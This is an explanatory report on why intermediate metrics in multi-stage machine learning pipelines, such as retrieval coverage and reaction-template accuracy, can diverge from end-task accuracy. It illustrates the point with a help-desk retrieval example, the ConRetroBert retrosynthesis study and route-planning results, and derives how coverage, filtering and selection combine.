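# Why intermediate metrics diverge from end-task accuracy in multi-stage machine learning pipelines, and how to tell whether a gain is real

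## Pipelines, intermediate metrics and end-task accuracy

A multi-stage pipeline is a machine learning system that produces its output in steps, each using the result of the previous one. Question-answering assistants, self-driving cars and many code-repair tools are built this way. Their developers usually score the separate steps as well as the final output, and a step can improve by its own measure while the system as a whole gets worse. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model can make the models after it perform worse, even after retraining those later models. They observed this in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images.

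Suppose a customer asks a shop's online help desk how long she has to return a laptop. A search component returns the ten shop documents it ranks highest. A second component drops the ones that look off-topic, a third merges copies, and a language model writes an answer from the rest. Each of these four steps is a *stage*, and the documents passed between them are *candidates*, which a later stage may keep, drop or choose. The second stage is a *filter*. The third performs *deduplication*, so that candidates that amount to the same thing count once. The language model is the *reader*. Its work includes *selection*, which means choosing which document to rely on when they disagree.

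Suppose four documents in the collection answer the laptop question, and the search returns ten candidates, including three of those four. The filter then drops four candidates, including one of the good three. The other two are copies of the same returns policy, so deduplication merges them, and the reader receives five documents, one of which contains the answer. The earlier losses don't affect the result if the reader relies on that document, but retrieving and keeping it doesn't help if the reader relies on a leftover page about Christmas returns instead.

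### What each measure counts

To test the help desk, the shop's engineers write 100 questions. For each question, they label the document they wrote it from and mark every other document that would answer it.

| Measure | What it counts | Help-desk figure |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k accuracy | Share of questions whose labelled document is among the first k in the ranked list | 64% for k = 5, 78% for k = 10 |
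| Recall@k | Share of the relevant documents that appear among the first k retrieved, averaged over questions | 75% on the laptop question (3 of 4), 70% over all questions, for k = 10 |
| Coverage | Share of questions with at least one right candidate in the pool | 86% after the search, 80% after the filter and deduplication |
| Selection accuracy | Among questions whose pool holds a right candidate, the share where the reader relies on a right one | 85% (68 of 80) |
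| End-task accuracy | Share of questions with a right final answer | 71% |

The reader answers correctly in all 68 cases where it relies on a right document, and it answers three more questions correctly from memory, for a total of 71. Top-k accuracy, recall@k and coverage are *intermediate metrics* here because they score the output of a stage before the last. An intermediate metric becomes a *proxy*, a measure used in place of the outcome one cares about, when someone uses it to judge the whole pipeline. An engineer who reports the 78% as the help desk's success rate is using a proxy and overstates the rate by seven points.

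The names vary from paper to paper. *CrossModalQA* (2026), a benchmark for systems that search both text and images, gives compact definitions. If G is the set of relevant items for a question and R the first k retrieved, then

- recall@k = |R ∩ G| / |G|
- precision@k = |R ∩ G| / k
- hit@k = 1 if R and G share at least one item, and 0 otherwise.

On the laptop question these come to 0.75, 0.3 and 1. Hit@k averaged over questions is coverage measured straight after retrieval. *TIGER* (2026), a paper on matching enzymes to reactions, equates it with top-k accuracy, which is correct when each query has a single right item. *Generative Query Expansion with Multilingual LLMs for Cross-Lingual Information Retrieval* (2025) points out that recall@k is also the same in that case, which is probably why people use the three names loosely. The numbers can differ when a query has several relevant documents.

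Lenient and strict measures of retrieval differ most on questions that need several documents. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) reports both. The lenient measure is the share of required passages that a search finds, which the paper calls "coverage" and this report calls recall. The strict one counts a question only if all the required passages are in the first ten results. On questions about company financial filings, the same retriever scored 73% on the lenient measure and 47% on the strict one. For such questions, the "right candidate" in this report's definition of coverage has to be a complete set of evidence, or coverage will look much better than it is.

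Even the strict measure poorly predicts how many final answers are right. Cho and Lee ran their nine retrievers with the same reader, the language model GPT-5 Mini. On the financial questions, the retrievers found all the evidence 42.5% of the time on average, yet 55.9% of the final answers were right. The reader could answer many of these questions without retrieval, getting 42.3% right when given no documents. On patents, the retrievers found all the evidence 60.6% of the time, but only 58.4% of the answers were right, because the reader often failed to use technical evidence it was given.

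Candidates can also be lost between the search and the reader. Bala (2026), in *Recall Is Not Enough*, studied systems that compress the retrieved passages to fit a small word budget before the reader sees them. For 27% of the questions where the search had found every needed document, compression removed the answer. This figure is somewhat too high, because a few of those answers survived in paraphrase. The reader gave exactly the right answer in 50% of cases when the answer survived and in 11% when it did not. Recall was perfect in both groups because it is measured on the retrieved list, before compression.

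### Why measure the middle at all

In *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call end-to-end evaluation "the only way to know" whether improving a component helps the task. They then explain that people use other evaluations because running large systems end to end is often very expensive.

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) studied pipelines much like the help desk, with eight adjustable stages and two to five options for each, which makes 30,720 possible pipelines. Testing 450 configurations took 310 hours and cost about $5,200. They estimate that trying every combination would cost over $600,000 in language-model fees alone.

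Intermediate metrics also require less human labour. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) observes that once someone has judged a document relevant, that judgement can be reused for every retriever tested later, whereas each newly written answer needs a new judgement. Retraining a model and recomputing its error is also far quicker than running a live test. *Optimizing things*, a blog post on recommendation systems, estimates that a live test of two algorithms takes about two weeks and yields roughly one bit of information, namely which of them won.

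The remaining reason to track intermediate metrics is that they help locate failures. From an end-task accuracy of 71%, the shop's engineers can see that 29 answers were wrong, but not why. The intermediate figures show that the search found no right document for 14 questions, the filter removed the last right document for another 6, and the reader relied on a wrong document for 12 despite having a right one. Three of these 32 questions were still answered correctly from memory, which leaves the 29 wrong answers. An engineer with a week to spare would do better to work on the search or the reader than on the filter. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) both recommend scoring components and final answers together, because final answers alone don't show where a failure began and component scores alone can miss faults in how the parts fit together.

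### Three uses, each harder on the metric

An intermediate metric is easiest to use for finding faults, because it only has to describe its own stage correctly. If coverage drops from 86% to 80% across the filter, the filter lost six questions, regardless of what the reader would have done with them, and someone can confirm this by reading those six questions.

Choosing between systems is harder because the metric has to rank them in the same order as end-task accuracy would. Resnik and Lin (2010), in *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, describe two ways that stages interact. Errors can multiply. If four stages each succeed 90% of the time, independently, and any one failure ruins the output, the pipeline succeeds only 66% of the time. Later stages can also make up for errors in earlier ones. Resnik and Lin report that search across languages worked about as well as search within one language, even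 though the translation step was little better than word for word, because queries and documents express the same idea in several words and some of those words are translated correctly. A developer who chose translation systems by the quality of their prose could have put a great deal of effort into translation for little gain in search.

Still, intermediate metrics are often a good guide to end-task performance. Samuel and colleagues compared 15 text-retrieval set-ups and 10 for video, and found that set-ups that retrieved more of the needed information generally led to reports that covered more of it. The link was weaker in systems that search repeatedly and rewrite their queries between searches, which can partly compensate for a bad retriever.

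A metric is hardest to rely on when it is the training target, because training changes a system in whatever way raises the score, including ways that nobody had seen when they checked the score against the outcome. Good evidence for this comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers, usually after learning from people's preferences. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately reward models tell good answers from bad, then tested them in two uses. When they picked the best of 16 finished answers, benchmark score and results correlated at 0.87 across 113 reward models. In 17 runs that used reward models to train a language model, the benchmark score was only a rough guide to which would do worst. Reward models with decent and very good scores gave about equally good training results, and some with top scores gave bad ones because they came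 from a different model family than the model being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best one for picking among answers but can be a worse training target than a less accurate one.

So "this metric correlates with the outcome" is an incomplete recommendation. It needs the use attached.

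### What "the metric went up" claims

Suppose the shop's engineers install a new search component and top-10 accuracy rises from 78% to 82%. People tend to draw three conclusions from this at once, and the evidence for each is different.

One is that the difference is not due to chance. Four questions out of a hundred changed the figure, and a different hundred questions, or a rerun if the system has some randomness, might change it back. Statistical evidence for this claim comes from testing more questions, repeating the runs, and comparing the two systems question by question.

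A higher intermediate score doesn't always mean that the stage does its own job better, even when the rise is perfectly repeatable. Suppose the old search returned an unlabelled copy of the returns policy and the new one returns the labelled original. Top-10 accuracy would rise on any sample of questions, but coverage would stay at 86% because the reader already had the text. The size of this problem depends on the collection. In Cho and Lee's financial filings, 63% of facts also appear in some other passage, against 1.4% in their Wikipedia sample. On the filings, a test with one labelled passage per fact will therefore often mark a good retriever down for returning another passage that contains the fact. Adding test questions won't fix this, because someone has to check what the search returned and correct the labels.

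The last claim is that the final output is better. To test it, the engineers have to run both versions through to the reader and count right answers. A gain at one stage may shrink or vanish by then, and gains can shrink even on the stage's own metric when changes are combined. Levy and colleagues took the three changes that, tested one at a time, most improved how high relevant documents ranked. The separate gains added up to a predicted 47% improvement. A pipeline that combined the changes improved by only 17%, apparently because reranking the documents had already done some of the filtering that another change was meant to do. The changes that helped retrieval were also not the ones that kept answers faithful to the documents, and optimizing for one sometimes hurt the other.

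End-task accuracy needs its own statistical check, even when the result for top-10 accuracy is solid. On a test of 100 questions, a rise from 71% to 74% is only three more correct answers, and the standard error on the 71% is about 4.5 points.

### When the end task is itself a stand-in

End-task accuracy, treated so far as the thing that matters, is often itself a proxy. SWE-bench Verified gives AI systems real issues from open-source software projects and counts a fix as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests. The research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 AI-written changes as they would in real life. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score,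 even after adjusting for the reviewers' own strictness (they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted). The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had a single attempt with no feedback, so the size of the gap is not a guide to how current systems would do. METR also thinks better prompting would close much of the gap.

One response is to redefine the end task. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that scores whether a maintainer would accept a code change. In one task, a model must send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. Users would see the same text either way, but the solution fails because a later edit to the function could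 redirect only part of each long warning.

A maintainer's approval is itself a proxy for software that serves its users well. Resnik and Lin describe the same kind of chain for a search engine: evaluators can score its answers, watch people use it in a laboratory, or release it and see whether people come back, with less experimental control at each step. *Optimizing things* extends the chain to shareholder value, which no company can measure under two versions of its own product, and recommends instead measures that track the goal, are available quickly and have little noise. A model's own error is available quickly and has little noise, but it tracks the goal poorly. Where to stop along the chain depends on who is using the measure. The help desk's 71% is the outcome for the engineer tuning the search, but a proxy for the manager who wants fewer customers to call afterwards.

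## A case in which three intermediate metrics fell and accuracy rose

*ConRetroBert* (Basher, Garibay and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a program that works out how to make a molecule. The newer version did worse on three measures of its intermediate output. It ranked the labelled chemical rule first less often, more of its first choices didn't fit the molecule, and its top ten choices led to fewer distinct answers. But it gave the right final answer first more often. The paper reports enough intermediate results to trace much of how this happened.

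### Working backwards from a molecule

Retrosynthesis is the task of predicting which reactants would make a desired molecule, called the *product*. Paracetamol forms when 4-aminophenol reacts with acetic anhydride, so a program given paracetamol might propose those two chemicals. *Single-step* retrosynthesis covers one reaction. To plan a whole synthesis, a program repeats the step on each reactant until a laboratory can buy everything that remains.

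ConRetroBert relies on *reaction templates*, which are rules for running one kind of reaction backwards. A template specifies a pattern of atoms to look for in the product and how to rewrite it. For instance, where a nitrogen atom carries an acetyl group, a template might remove the group and add acetic anhydride to the reactants. Software extracts templates from records of known reactions, and two slightly different templates can produce the same reactants from the same product. The library in this study holds 13,721 of them. The program then works as follows:

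1. A trained model scores the templates against the product and ranks them.
2. The program applies the top 50, keeping up to four results from each, because a pattern can occur at several places in a molecule.
3. Templates that don't apply to the product give no result and drop out.
4. The program writes each remaining set of reactants in a standard form, so that the same chemicals always give the same text.
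5. It merges duplicates, and each merged set keeps the best score of any template that produced it.
6. It ranks the distinct reactant sets by score.

The trained model does only the ranking. Everything after that is filtering, deduplication and selection by fixed rules.

Basher and colleagues tested the program on about 5,000 reactions from USPTO-50k, a standard collection of reactions from US patents. Each test reaction comes with its recorded reactants and with the template that software extracted from it, which serves as the label. They report these measures, among others:

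- *Reaction top-k accuracy* is the share of products whose recorded reactants are among the first k distinct reactant sets. At k = 1 it is the end-task accuracy.
- *Template top-k accuracy* is the share of products with a labelled template among the first k in the ranking, before the program applies any.
- *Applicability rate at k* is the share of the first k templates, pooled over all products, that give at least one result, right or wrong.
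- *Distinct reactant sets at k* is the average number of different reactant sets that the first k templates produce.
- *Yield coverage at k* is the share of products for which at least one of the first k templates produces the recorded reactants, whether or not that template is the labelled one.

Yield coverage is coverage measured on the first k templates, including any that don't apply. "Yield" here doesn't refer to the amount of product a real reaction gives. Reaction accuracy counts positions only after the templates that don't apply are removed. Yield coverage at 1 can therefore be lower than reaction top-1 accuracy, which would be impossible if both were computed from the same list.

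### A toy molecule

Suppose the product is paracetamol and the recorded reactants are 4-aminophenol and acetic anhydride. Model X's first choice is a template for splitting an ester, which doesn't apply because paracetamol has no ester. Its second choice is an unlabelled template that removes the acetyl group and gives the recorded reactants. Model Y's first choice is a template that adds a benzyl group to paracetamol's oxygen, since chemists sometimes make molecules of this kind by removing such a group. This template applies but doesn't give the recorded reactants. Model Y's second choice is the labelled template, which does.

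| Measure on this molecule | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled template in the first two | No | Yes |
| Applicability rate at 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Distinct reactant sets at 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Right reactants from one of the first two (yield coverage) | Yes | Yes |
| First answer right | Yes | No |

Model Y does better than Model X on the first three measures and ties on the fourth, but only Model X's first answer is right. An inapplicable template doesn't hurt Model X's accuracy, because the program skips it and moves the next one up. A template that applies but gives the wrong reactants stays in first place. Model Y still has the higher applicability rate, because that measure counts a skipped template as a failure and any template that applies as a success, even if its reactants are wrong.

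### The measured reversal

ConRetroBert's model has two neural networks, called encoders. One turns the product into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a template, and the score is the similarity of the two lists. Training has two phases, which the paper calls Stage 1 and Stage 2, though they are not stages of the pipeline. The first phase trains the encoders to match each product with its labelled template rather than with templates from other reactions in the same batch.

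The second phase concentrates on templates that are easy to confuse. For each product x it assembles a set C of 64 templates, made up of the labelled ones and others that mostly score high for that product. The model's scores s become probabilities over this set:

p(t | x) = exp s(x, t) / Σ exp s(x, t′), summed over every t′ in C.

Training raises the probability of the labelled templates. It treats an unlabelled template as a mistake even if the finished program would be scored as fully correct for using it, because it gives exactly the right reactants.

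In the *frozen* version, the template encoder stays fixed during the second phase and only the product encoder learns. In *EMA Mid*, the last three of the template encoder's six layers learn too. The program finds the confusable templates using an index of the template encoder's outputs, which goes out of date if the encoder changes quickly. EMA Mid therefore builds the index from an exponential moving average of the encoder, which changes more slowly. After each update, the averaged copy's weights become 0.999 times their old values plus 0.001 times the current encoder's weights.

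| Measure | Frozen | EMA Mid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template top-1 accuracy | 38.27% | 37.25% | −1.02 |
| Applicability rate at 1 | 63.18% | 59.69% | −3.49 |
| Distinct reactant sets at 10 | 3.33 | 3.21 | −0.12 |
| Yield coverage at 1 | 44.12% | 42.08% | −2.04 |
| Template top-10 accuracy | 67.85% | 70.23% | +2.38 |
| Yield coverage at 5 | 64.76% | 67.13% | +2.37 |
| **Reaction top-1 accuracy** | **61.28%** | **62.44%** | **+1.16** |

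The template and reaction accuracies are averages over three training runs. The gain in reaction accuracy is large compared with the spread between runs, though that alone doesn't rule out chance. The paper gives a single figure for each of the other measures.

The measures that fell mostly describe the very top of the template ranking, while the two intermediate measures that rose also cover templates further down. Accuracy can rise even when the top of the ranking gets worse, because the first template doesn't apply to a large share of products and so the final answer doesn't always come from it.

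### Where the extra right answers came from

If the first-ranked template applies, its result heads the final list; otherwise, a lower-ranked template's result can take that place. With that rule, the published figures allow two rough estimates. The applicability rate minus yield coverage at 1 is the share of products for which the first template applied but produced only wrong reactants. Reaction top-1 accuracy minus yield coverage at 1 is the share for which the first template didn't apply and a lower-ranked one gave the correct top result.

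| What happened to the product | After first phase | Frozen | EMA Mid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First template gave the right reactants | 24.0% | 44.1% | 42.1% |
| First template applied but gave only wrong reactants | 20.1% | 19.1% | 17.6% |
| First template didn't apply, first answer still right | 26.5% | 17.2% | 20.4% |
| First template didn't apply, first answer wrong | 29.4% | 19.7% | 20.0% |

These estimates assume that all the measures use the same ranking, and they mix three-run averages with single figures. One template can also give several results with equal scores, so the right reactants don't always come first even when the first template produces them. This makes the rescued shares slightly too low.

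EMA Mid lost about 2.0 points where the first template was right and gained about 3.2 points from rescues, for a net gain of 1.2 points. Its lower applicability partly helped, because 1.5 points of the 3.5-point fall were first templates that would have applied and given a wrong answer. Rescues also succeeded more often, in about 51% of the cases where the first template failed to apply, compared with 47% for the frozen version.

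Basher and colleagues similarly attribute the result to better "conversion from retrieved template sets to final reactant predictions", and point out that EMA Mid more often has a template that gives the right reactants among its first 5, 10 or 20. That doesn't show that the right reactants came first, since a good template in fourth place helps only if the three above it fail or agree with it. The paper doesn't report how often that happened, or whether good templates moved up or wrong but applicable ones moved down. Comparing the two rankings after removing the inapplicable templates from both would answer this.

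The results for another version, *Snapshot + KLD*, are a reason for caution about yield coverage. This version replaces the moving average with a copy of the encoder saved at the start of each epoch, and penalises the model for drifting away from that copy. It slightly beat EMA Mid on yield coverage at 5 (67.29%) and template top-10 accuracy (70.39%), but its reaction top-1 accuracy was lower (61.98%). Yield coverage and template accuracy moved with reaction accuracy in the main comparison, but choosing between these two versions by either one would have favoured the version with lower reaction accuracy, although the differences are small.

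Snapshot + KLD achieved 0.7 of the 1.16-point gain without a moving average, so a large part of the improvement may come from letting the template encoder learn in a controlled way. The frozen version and EMA Mid also differ in learning rate and in whether training refreshes the index. Comparing them shows that the whole EMA Mid recipe works better than the frozen version, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the averaging.

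The paper's appendix also gives two accounts of how many templates the program considers at test time. In one, a fast search fetches 256 templates and the model keeps 128 after rescoring them. In the other, the search fetches 4,096 and the model keeps 2,048. Both pools are larger than the 50 templates that the program applies, so the discrepancy may not matter much. But a template that the search misses cannot reach the final ranking, and anyone trying to reproduce the figures would need to know which account is right.

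### More usable and more varied, but less accurate

Choosing the version with the most usable and varied proposals would have meant less accurate first answers. That version, *EMA + ALT*, alternates between freezing the template encoder for ten epochs and training it for two. Of the five models that Basher and colleagues compared on applicability rate at 10, it had the highest rate (37.4%, against 35.1% for the frozen version and 34.1% for EMA Mid). It also produced the most distinct reactant sets from its first ten templates, 3.57 on average. Its reaction top-1 accuracy was 60.7%, below both of the others. Its reaction top-5 accuracy was higher than the frozen version's (84.2% against 82.5%), so the extra variety may have been useful to a chemist willing to read further down the list.

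Like the help desk's top-10 accuracy, template accuracy gives no credit for an unlabelled candidate that leads to the right answer. Basher and colleagues attribute 1,339 (42.8%) of EMA Mid's 3,129 correct first answers to a template other than the labelled one. The share was 5% for deprotections, which remove a temporary protective group, and 69% for reactions that form heterocycles, which are rings containing at least one atom other than carbon. In every case, the two templates belonged to the same broad class of reaction.

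The 42.8% figure is uncertain. The appendix describes these cases as ones where the top template was unlabelled but gave the right reactants. That can't be true if "top" means first-ranked, because the first-ranked template gave the right reactants for only about 2,100 products in all. The count may also include some answers that the labelled template gave from second place or lower, because the paper credits labelled templates with 1,790 right answers, close to the number of products where a labelled template ranked first (about 1,860).

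Faulty labels explain little of the gap between template and reaction accuracy. For about 2% of the test reactions, software couldn't extract a usable template that regenerates the recorded reactants. Leaving these reactions out raises EMA Mid's top-1 accuracy only from 62.5% to 63.4%. A better-trained model narrows the gap much more. When Basher and colleagues first trained a frozen version on 693,412 reactions from a larger patent collection, template top-1 accuracy reached 74.2% and reaction top-1 accuracy 75.4%. They treat this as a separate result because their check for overlap with the test set covered only reactions with valid templates.

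### When every measure rose together

The step from the first training phase to the frozen version is much easier to interpret, because these intermediate metrics rose along with reaction top-1 accuracy, which went from 50.5% to 61.3%. Template top-1 accuracy rose from 21.4% to 38.3%, the applicability rate at 1 from 44.1% to 63.2%, distinct reactant sets at 10 from 2.91 to 3.33, and yield coverage at 5 from 52.1% to 64.8%. Choosing between the two versions by any one of these metrics would have led to the better one.

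The template measures would have overstated the gain, though. The share of products whose first template gave the right reactants rose by 20 points, almost twice the gain in right first answers. As the accounting above shows, the program's filtering was already rescuing about 26% of products from an inapplicable first template after the first phase. Many of the improved rankings probably put a right template first for products that the program would have got right anyway. Rescues fell by about 9 points as a result, which offset part of the 20-point rise.

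### An earlier statement of the gap

*Modern Hopfield Networks for Few- and Zero-Shot Reaction Template Prediction* (Seidl, Renz and colleagues, 2021) describes MHNreact, a model that also compares a representation of the product with representations of the templates. The paper had already given three reasons why template and reactant accuracy differ. First, a wrong template can lead to the right reactants. Second, the right template can fit at several places in the molecule and so give several sets of reactants. Third, running a template involves checking whether it applies, so reactant accuracy can hide a model's failure to rule out inapplicable templates.

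They also made clear that applicability isn't enough, because a template can fit one part of a molecule while another part would interfere with the reaction. To test how well applicability alone would perform, they ranked templates by their frequency in the training data and removed those that didn't apply. On their smaller dataset, this put the labelled template first for 9.4% of products, compared with about 40% for MHNreact. On the larger one, the figure for the filtered ranking was 1.1%.

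Template accuracy may matter even when the goal is reactant accuracy. For MHNreact, Seidl and colleagues wanted a model that could avoid inapplicable templates by itself, because checking each one exactly is relatively slow. Trying several useless templates before reaching the right answer may not reduce accuracy, but it takes more work.

### From one reaction to a whole route

Reaction top-1 accuracy becomes an intermediate metric when a planner calls the model repeatedly to build a whole route. Basher and colleagues didn't test ConRetroBert in a planner, but list this as future work. Others have compared single-step models in planners and found that single-step accuracy poorly predicts the planner's results.

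In *Models Matter* (2023), Torren-Peraire, Hassen and colleagues ran the same planner with each of four models on 10,000 drug-like molecules. The planner counts a molecule as *solved* when it finds at least one route that ends in purchasable chemicals. They also ran it on 10,000 molecules with known routes from patents, and checked whether the known route was among the planner's first 50 proposed routes. The four models were AZF, a simple template model that comes with a widely used open-source planner; LocalRetro and MHNreact, which are newer template models; and Chemformer, which writes out the reactants without templates. All four were trained on the same set of about a million public reactions.

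| Model | Single-step top-1 | Single-step top-50 | Drug-like molecules solved | Known routes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZF | 54.7% | 93.5% | 66.3% | 61.8% |
| LocalRetro | 56.0% | 97.0% | 86.0% | 36.1% |
| Chemformer | 54.8% | 92.6% | 94.1% | 11.9% |
| MHNreact | 54.7% | 94.5% | 64.6% | 39.7% |

Chemformer and MHNreact differ by 0.1 percentage points in top-1 accuracy, but Chemformer's share of molecules solved is almost 30 points higher. *Mind the Retrosynthesis Gap* (2022), an earlier paper by much the same team, reports a similar contrast between MHNreact and LocalRetro and suggests speed as one cause, since a slow model lets the planner explore less before time runs out. Speed can't explain Chemformer's advantage over MHNreact, because both models ran to the eight-hour limit and Chemformer made fewer calls on average (147 against 169).

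Speed probably matters more in another of the paper's results. When Torren-Peraire and colleagues trained Chemformer on 18 million reactions from the drug company AstraZeneca instead of a sample of one million, its top-1 accuracy rose from 25.1% to 45.0%, measured on test reactions from each collection, but the share of molecules solved fell from 94.5% to 90.9%. The planner called the larger model only 75 times per molecule, down from 108.

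The number of molecules solved is also a doubtful measure. Maziarz, Tripp and colleagues (2023), in *Re-evaluating Retrosynthesis Algorithms with Syntheseus*, warn that a model which proposes unrealistic reactions can solve many molecules because it gives the planner easy ways to reach purchasable chemicals. Chemformer's results fit that description, since it solved the most molecules in both sets but recovered by far the fewest known routes. It also proposed more single-reaction routes, and some reactions with four or more reactants.

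A known route is only one way to make a molecule, so failing to recover it doesn't prove that the alternatives are bad. Chemformer also found 524 routes per molecule on average, against 159 for AZF, so more routes could push the known one out of the first 50. But none of the three newer models matched AZF at recovering known routes, even when Torren-Peraire and colleagues checked the first 1,000 routes.

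*TempRe* (Nguyen, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with the training data and planner held fixed. A model that writes reactants directly solved 97% of the patent molecules but ranked the known route first for only 16%. AZF solved 86% and ranked the known route first for 24%. A third model, which writes templates but may use only those seen in training, did well on both measures, with 96% and 27%. For one molecule whose recorded route has ten steps, the direct model proposed a four-step route. Nguyen and colleagues judged it chemically implausible, partly because one step combined two reactions that were unlikely to happen at once.

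Some of the disagreement between single-step and route results may come from poor measurement of single-step accuracy. Maziarz and colleagues found that merging duplicate answers raised the published top-5 accuracy of one model, GLN, by as much as 5.8% without changing the model. LocalRetro's published score used a looser rule for matching molecules that differ only in their three-dimensional arrangement, and later papers copied the score without noticing the difference. When Maziarz and colleagues scored both models the same way, LocalRetro's reported lead over GLN in top-1 accuracy disappeared.

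More careful scoring wouldn't close the whole gap, because top-k accuracy measures whether the recorded reaction is in the list, while a planner also uses the other reactions in it. Torren-Peraire and colleagues' planner adds 50 proposals at every step. If many of them wouldn't work in a laboratory, the planner can build a complete route out of them. Maziarz and colleagues therefore argue that the share of feasible proposals matters at least as much for planning as top-k accuracy, but measuring it well takes a chemist or a laboratory. They suggest using the number of molecules solved as a first check, then having expert chemists compare the routes.

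## Calculating how a gain passes through filtering, deduplication and selection

A pipeline that picks its output from a pool can fail in two ways. Either no right candidate reaches the last stage, or one does and the last stage picks something else. Multiplying the two success rates gives end-task accuracy:

A = C · s

Here A is end-task accuracy, C is coverage and s is selection accuracy. The formula assumes that an output can be correct only if the pool contained a correct candidate. C must be the coverage of the pool that the last stage chooses from, after all filtering and deduplication.

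On the help desk, C was 80% and s was 85%, so C · s was 68%. This leaves out the three correct answers that the reader gave from memory. Where such answers are common, as on Cho and Lee's financial questions, the formula needs another term and becomes A = C · s + M, where M is the share of inputs the pipeline gets right without using a correct candidate. For ConRetroBert, M is zero because every reactant set comes from a template in the pool.

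Without M, accuracy can't exceed coverage, and the gap between them shows which stage has room to improve. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026), a small language model wrote eight patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. At least one of the eight was correct for 79.0% of tasks, and an automatic selector chose a correct patch for 76.4%, so s was about 0.97. A perfect selector would have added only 2.6 points. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference, C − A, to judge selection methods.

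*The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (Wang, 2026) reports low coverage across eight datasets of products, films and news. The first 100 candidates included only 2–19% of the items that users went on to choose, and no reranker can recover the rest. Some published evaluations hide this limit by inserting the right item into the pool, which sets C to 1. On three Amazon datasets, a language model's ranking score was 92–95% lower with the candidates that the first stage actually returned than with the right item inserted.

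### When higher coverage lowers accuracy

If coverage changes by ΔC and selection accuracy by Δs, then

ΔA = s · ΔC + C · Δs + ΔC · Δs,

where C and s are the old values. Suppose a larger pool raises coverage from 0.80 to 0.88, but the selector finds the larger pool harder and s falls from 0.75 to 0.66.

| Term | Calculation | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| s · ΔC | 0.75 × 0.08 | +0.060 |
| C · Δs | 0.80 × (−0.09) | −0.072 |
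| ΔC · Δs | 0.08 × (−0.09) | −0.007 |
| Total | from 0.600 to 0.581 | −0.019 |

To break even, the new selection accuracy would have to be the old accuracy divided by the new coverage, 0.600 / 0.88 = 0.682.

Selection accuracy, s, can fall even if the selector does no worse on any input. Of 1,000 inputs, 800 had a right candidate before the change and 600 of those came out right, so s was 0.75. Suppose the change gives another 80 inputs a right candidate, but the selector fails on all 80 and its results on the original 800 stay the same. Then s drops to 600/880, which is again 0.682, only because the newly covered inputs are hard. If s drops below that, some inputs that used to come out right now come out wrong.

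The third term is small in this example, but it can be most of the effect when both factors start low. *Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail* (2026) tests two fixes for recommenders that overlook rarely chosen items, one for retrieval and one for ranking. On LastFM, a set of music-listening records, the separate gains in the share of such items reaching the top ten totaled 0.95 percentage points. Together, the fixes added 9.31 points. Each fix did little alone because the old ranking pushed newly retrieved items back out of the top ten, and the new ranking had already brought in every item available from the old retrieval. If s didn't depend on the pool, the joint gain would exceed the sum of the separate gains by exactly ΔC · Δs. Levy and colleagues' retrieval changes, by contrast, gained less together than predicted from the separate results. An engineer who tests changes only one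 at a time can therefore underestimate or overestimate their combined gain.

### Metrics that count different things

An intermediate metric often measures the share of all candidates that are right, while accuracy measures the share of inputs the pipeline gets right. Suppose a search returns ten documents for each of ten questions. The old version finds one relevant document for each of eight questions, so 8 of the 100 documents are relevant and coverage, the share of questions with at least one relevant document, is 80%. The new version finds four relevant documents for each of five questions and none for the rest, so 20 of the 100 documents are relevant but coverage falls to 50%. A metric that pools candidates overstates the value of adding right candidates where there already was one, and understates the value of finding the first one on a hard question. ConRetroBert's applicability rate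 pools templates over all products in this way.

Two metrics can also count the same unit at different depths in the list. A generative recommender is a model that directly generates the items a user may want next. Its first few outputs can go straight to the user, or it can pass hundreds of candidates to a separate ranker. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) reports that further training by reinforcement learning makes such models better at the first task and worse at the second, because it raises right items that are already near the top and lowers those further down. Suppose that, for 100 users, the number with a right item in the top 10 rises from 20 to 24, while the number with one in the top 500 falls from 60 to 54. This is a four-point gain for a team that shows users the first ten items, but a six-point loss of coverage for a team that passes 500 candidates to a ranker. The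 second team would mistake the loss for a gain if it measured only the top 10.

### What a filter hides and what it removes

A filter adds a factor to the formula. Let C₀ be coverage before the filter and q the share of right candidates that it keeps. If each input has one right candidate,

A = C₀ · q · s.

Suppose a new search raises coverage before the filter (C₀) from 0.80 to 0.88 by finding documents with less familiar wording, but the filter keeps 85% of the right documents instead of 95%. Coverage after the filter then falls from 0.760 to 0.748.

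A second right candidate protects against such losses. If the filter keeps each right document 80% of the time, independently, it removes a lone right document in 20% of cases but removes both documents in a pair in only 4%. On those questions, a search that finds the second document raises coverage after the filter from 80% to 96%. Recall also rises, but coverage before the filter stays the same.

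Filters also make some earlier errors harmless. Suppose the old search returns one right document, three that are on-topic but wrong, and six off-topic ones that the filter always drops. The new search returns one right document and nine that are on-topic but wrong. The share of on-topic documents rises from 40% to 100%, but the reader now has to find the right document among ten instead of four. Counting errors before the filter exaggerates the benefit of removing errors the filter would have caught.

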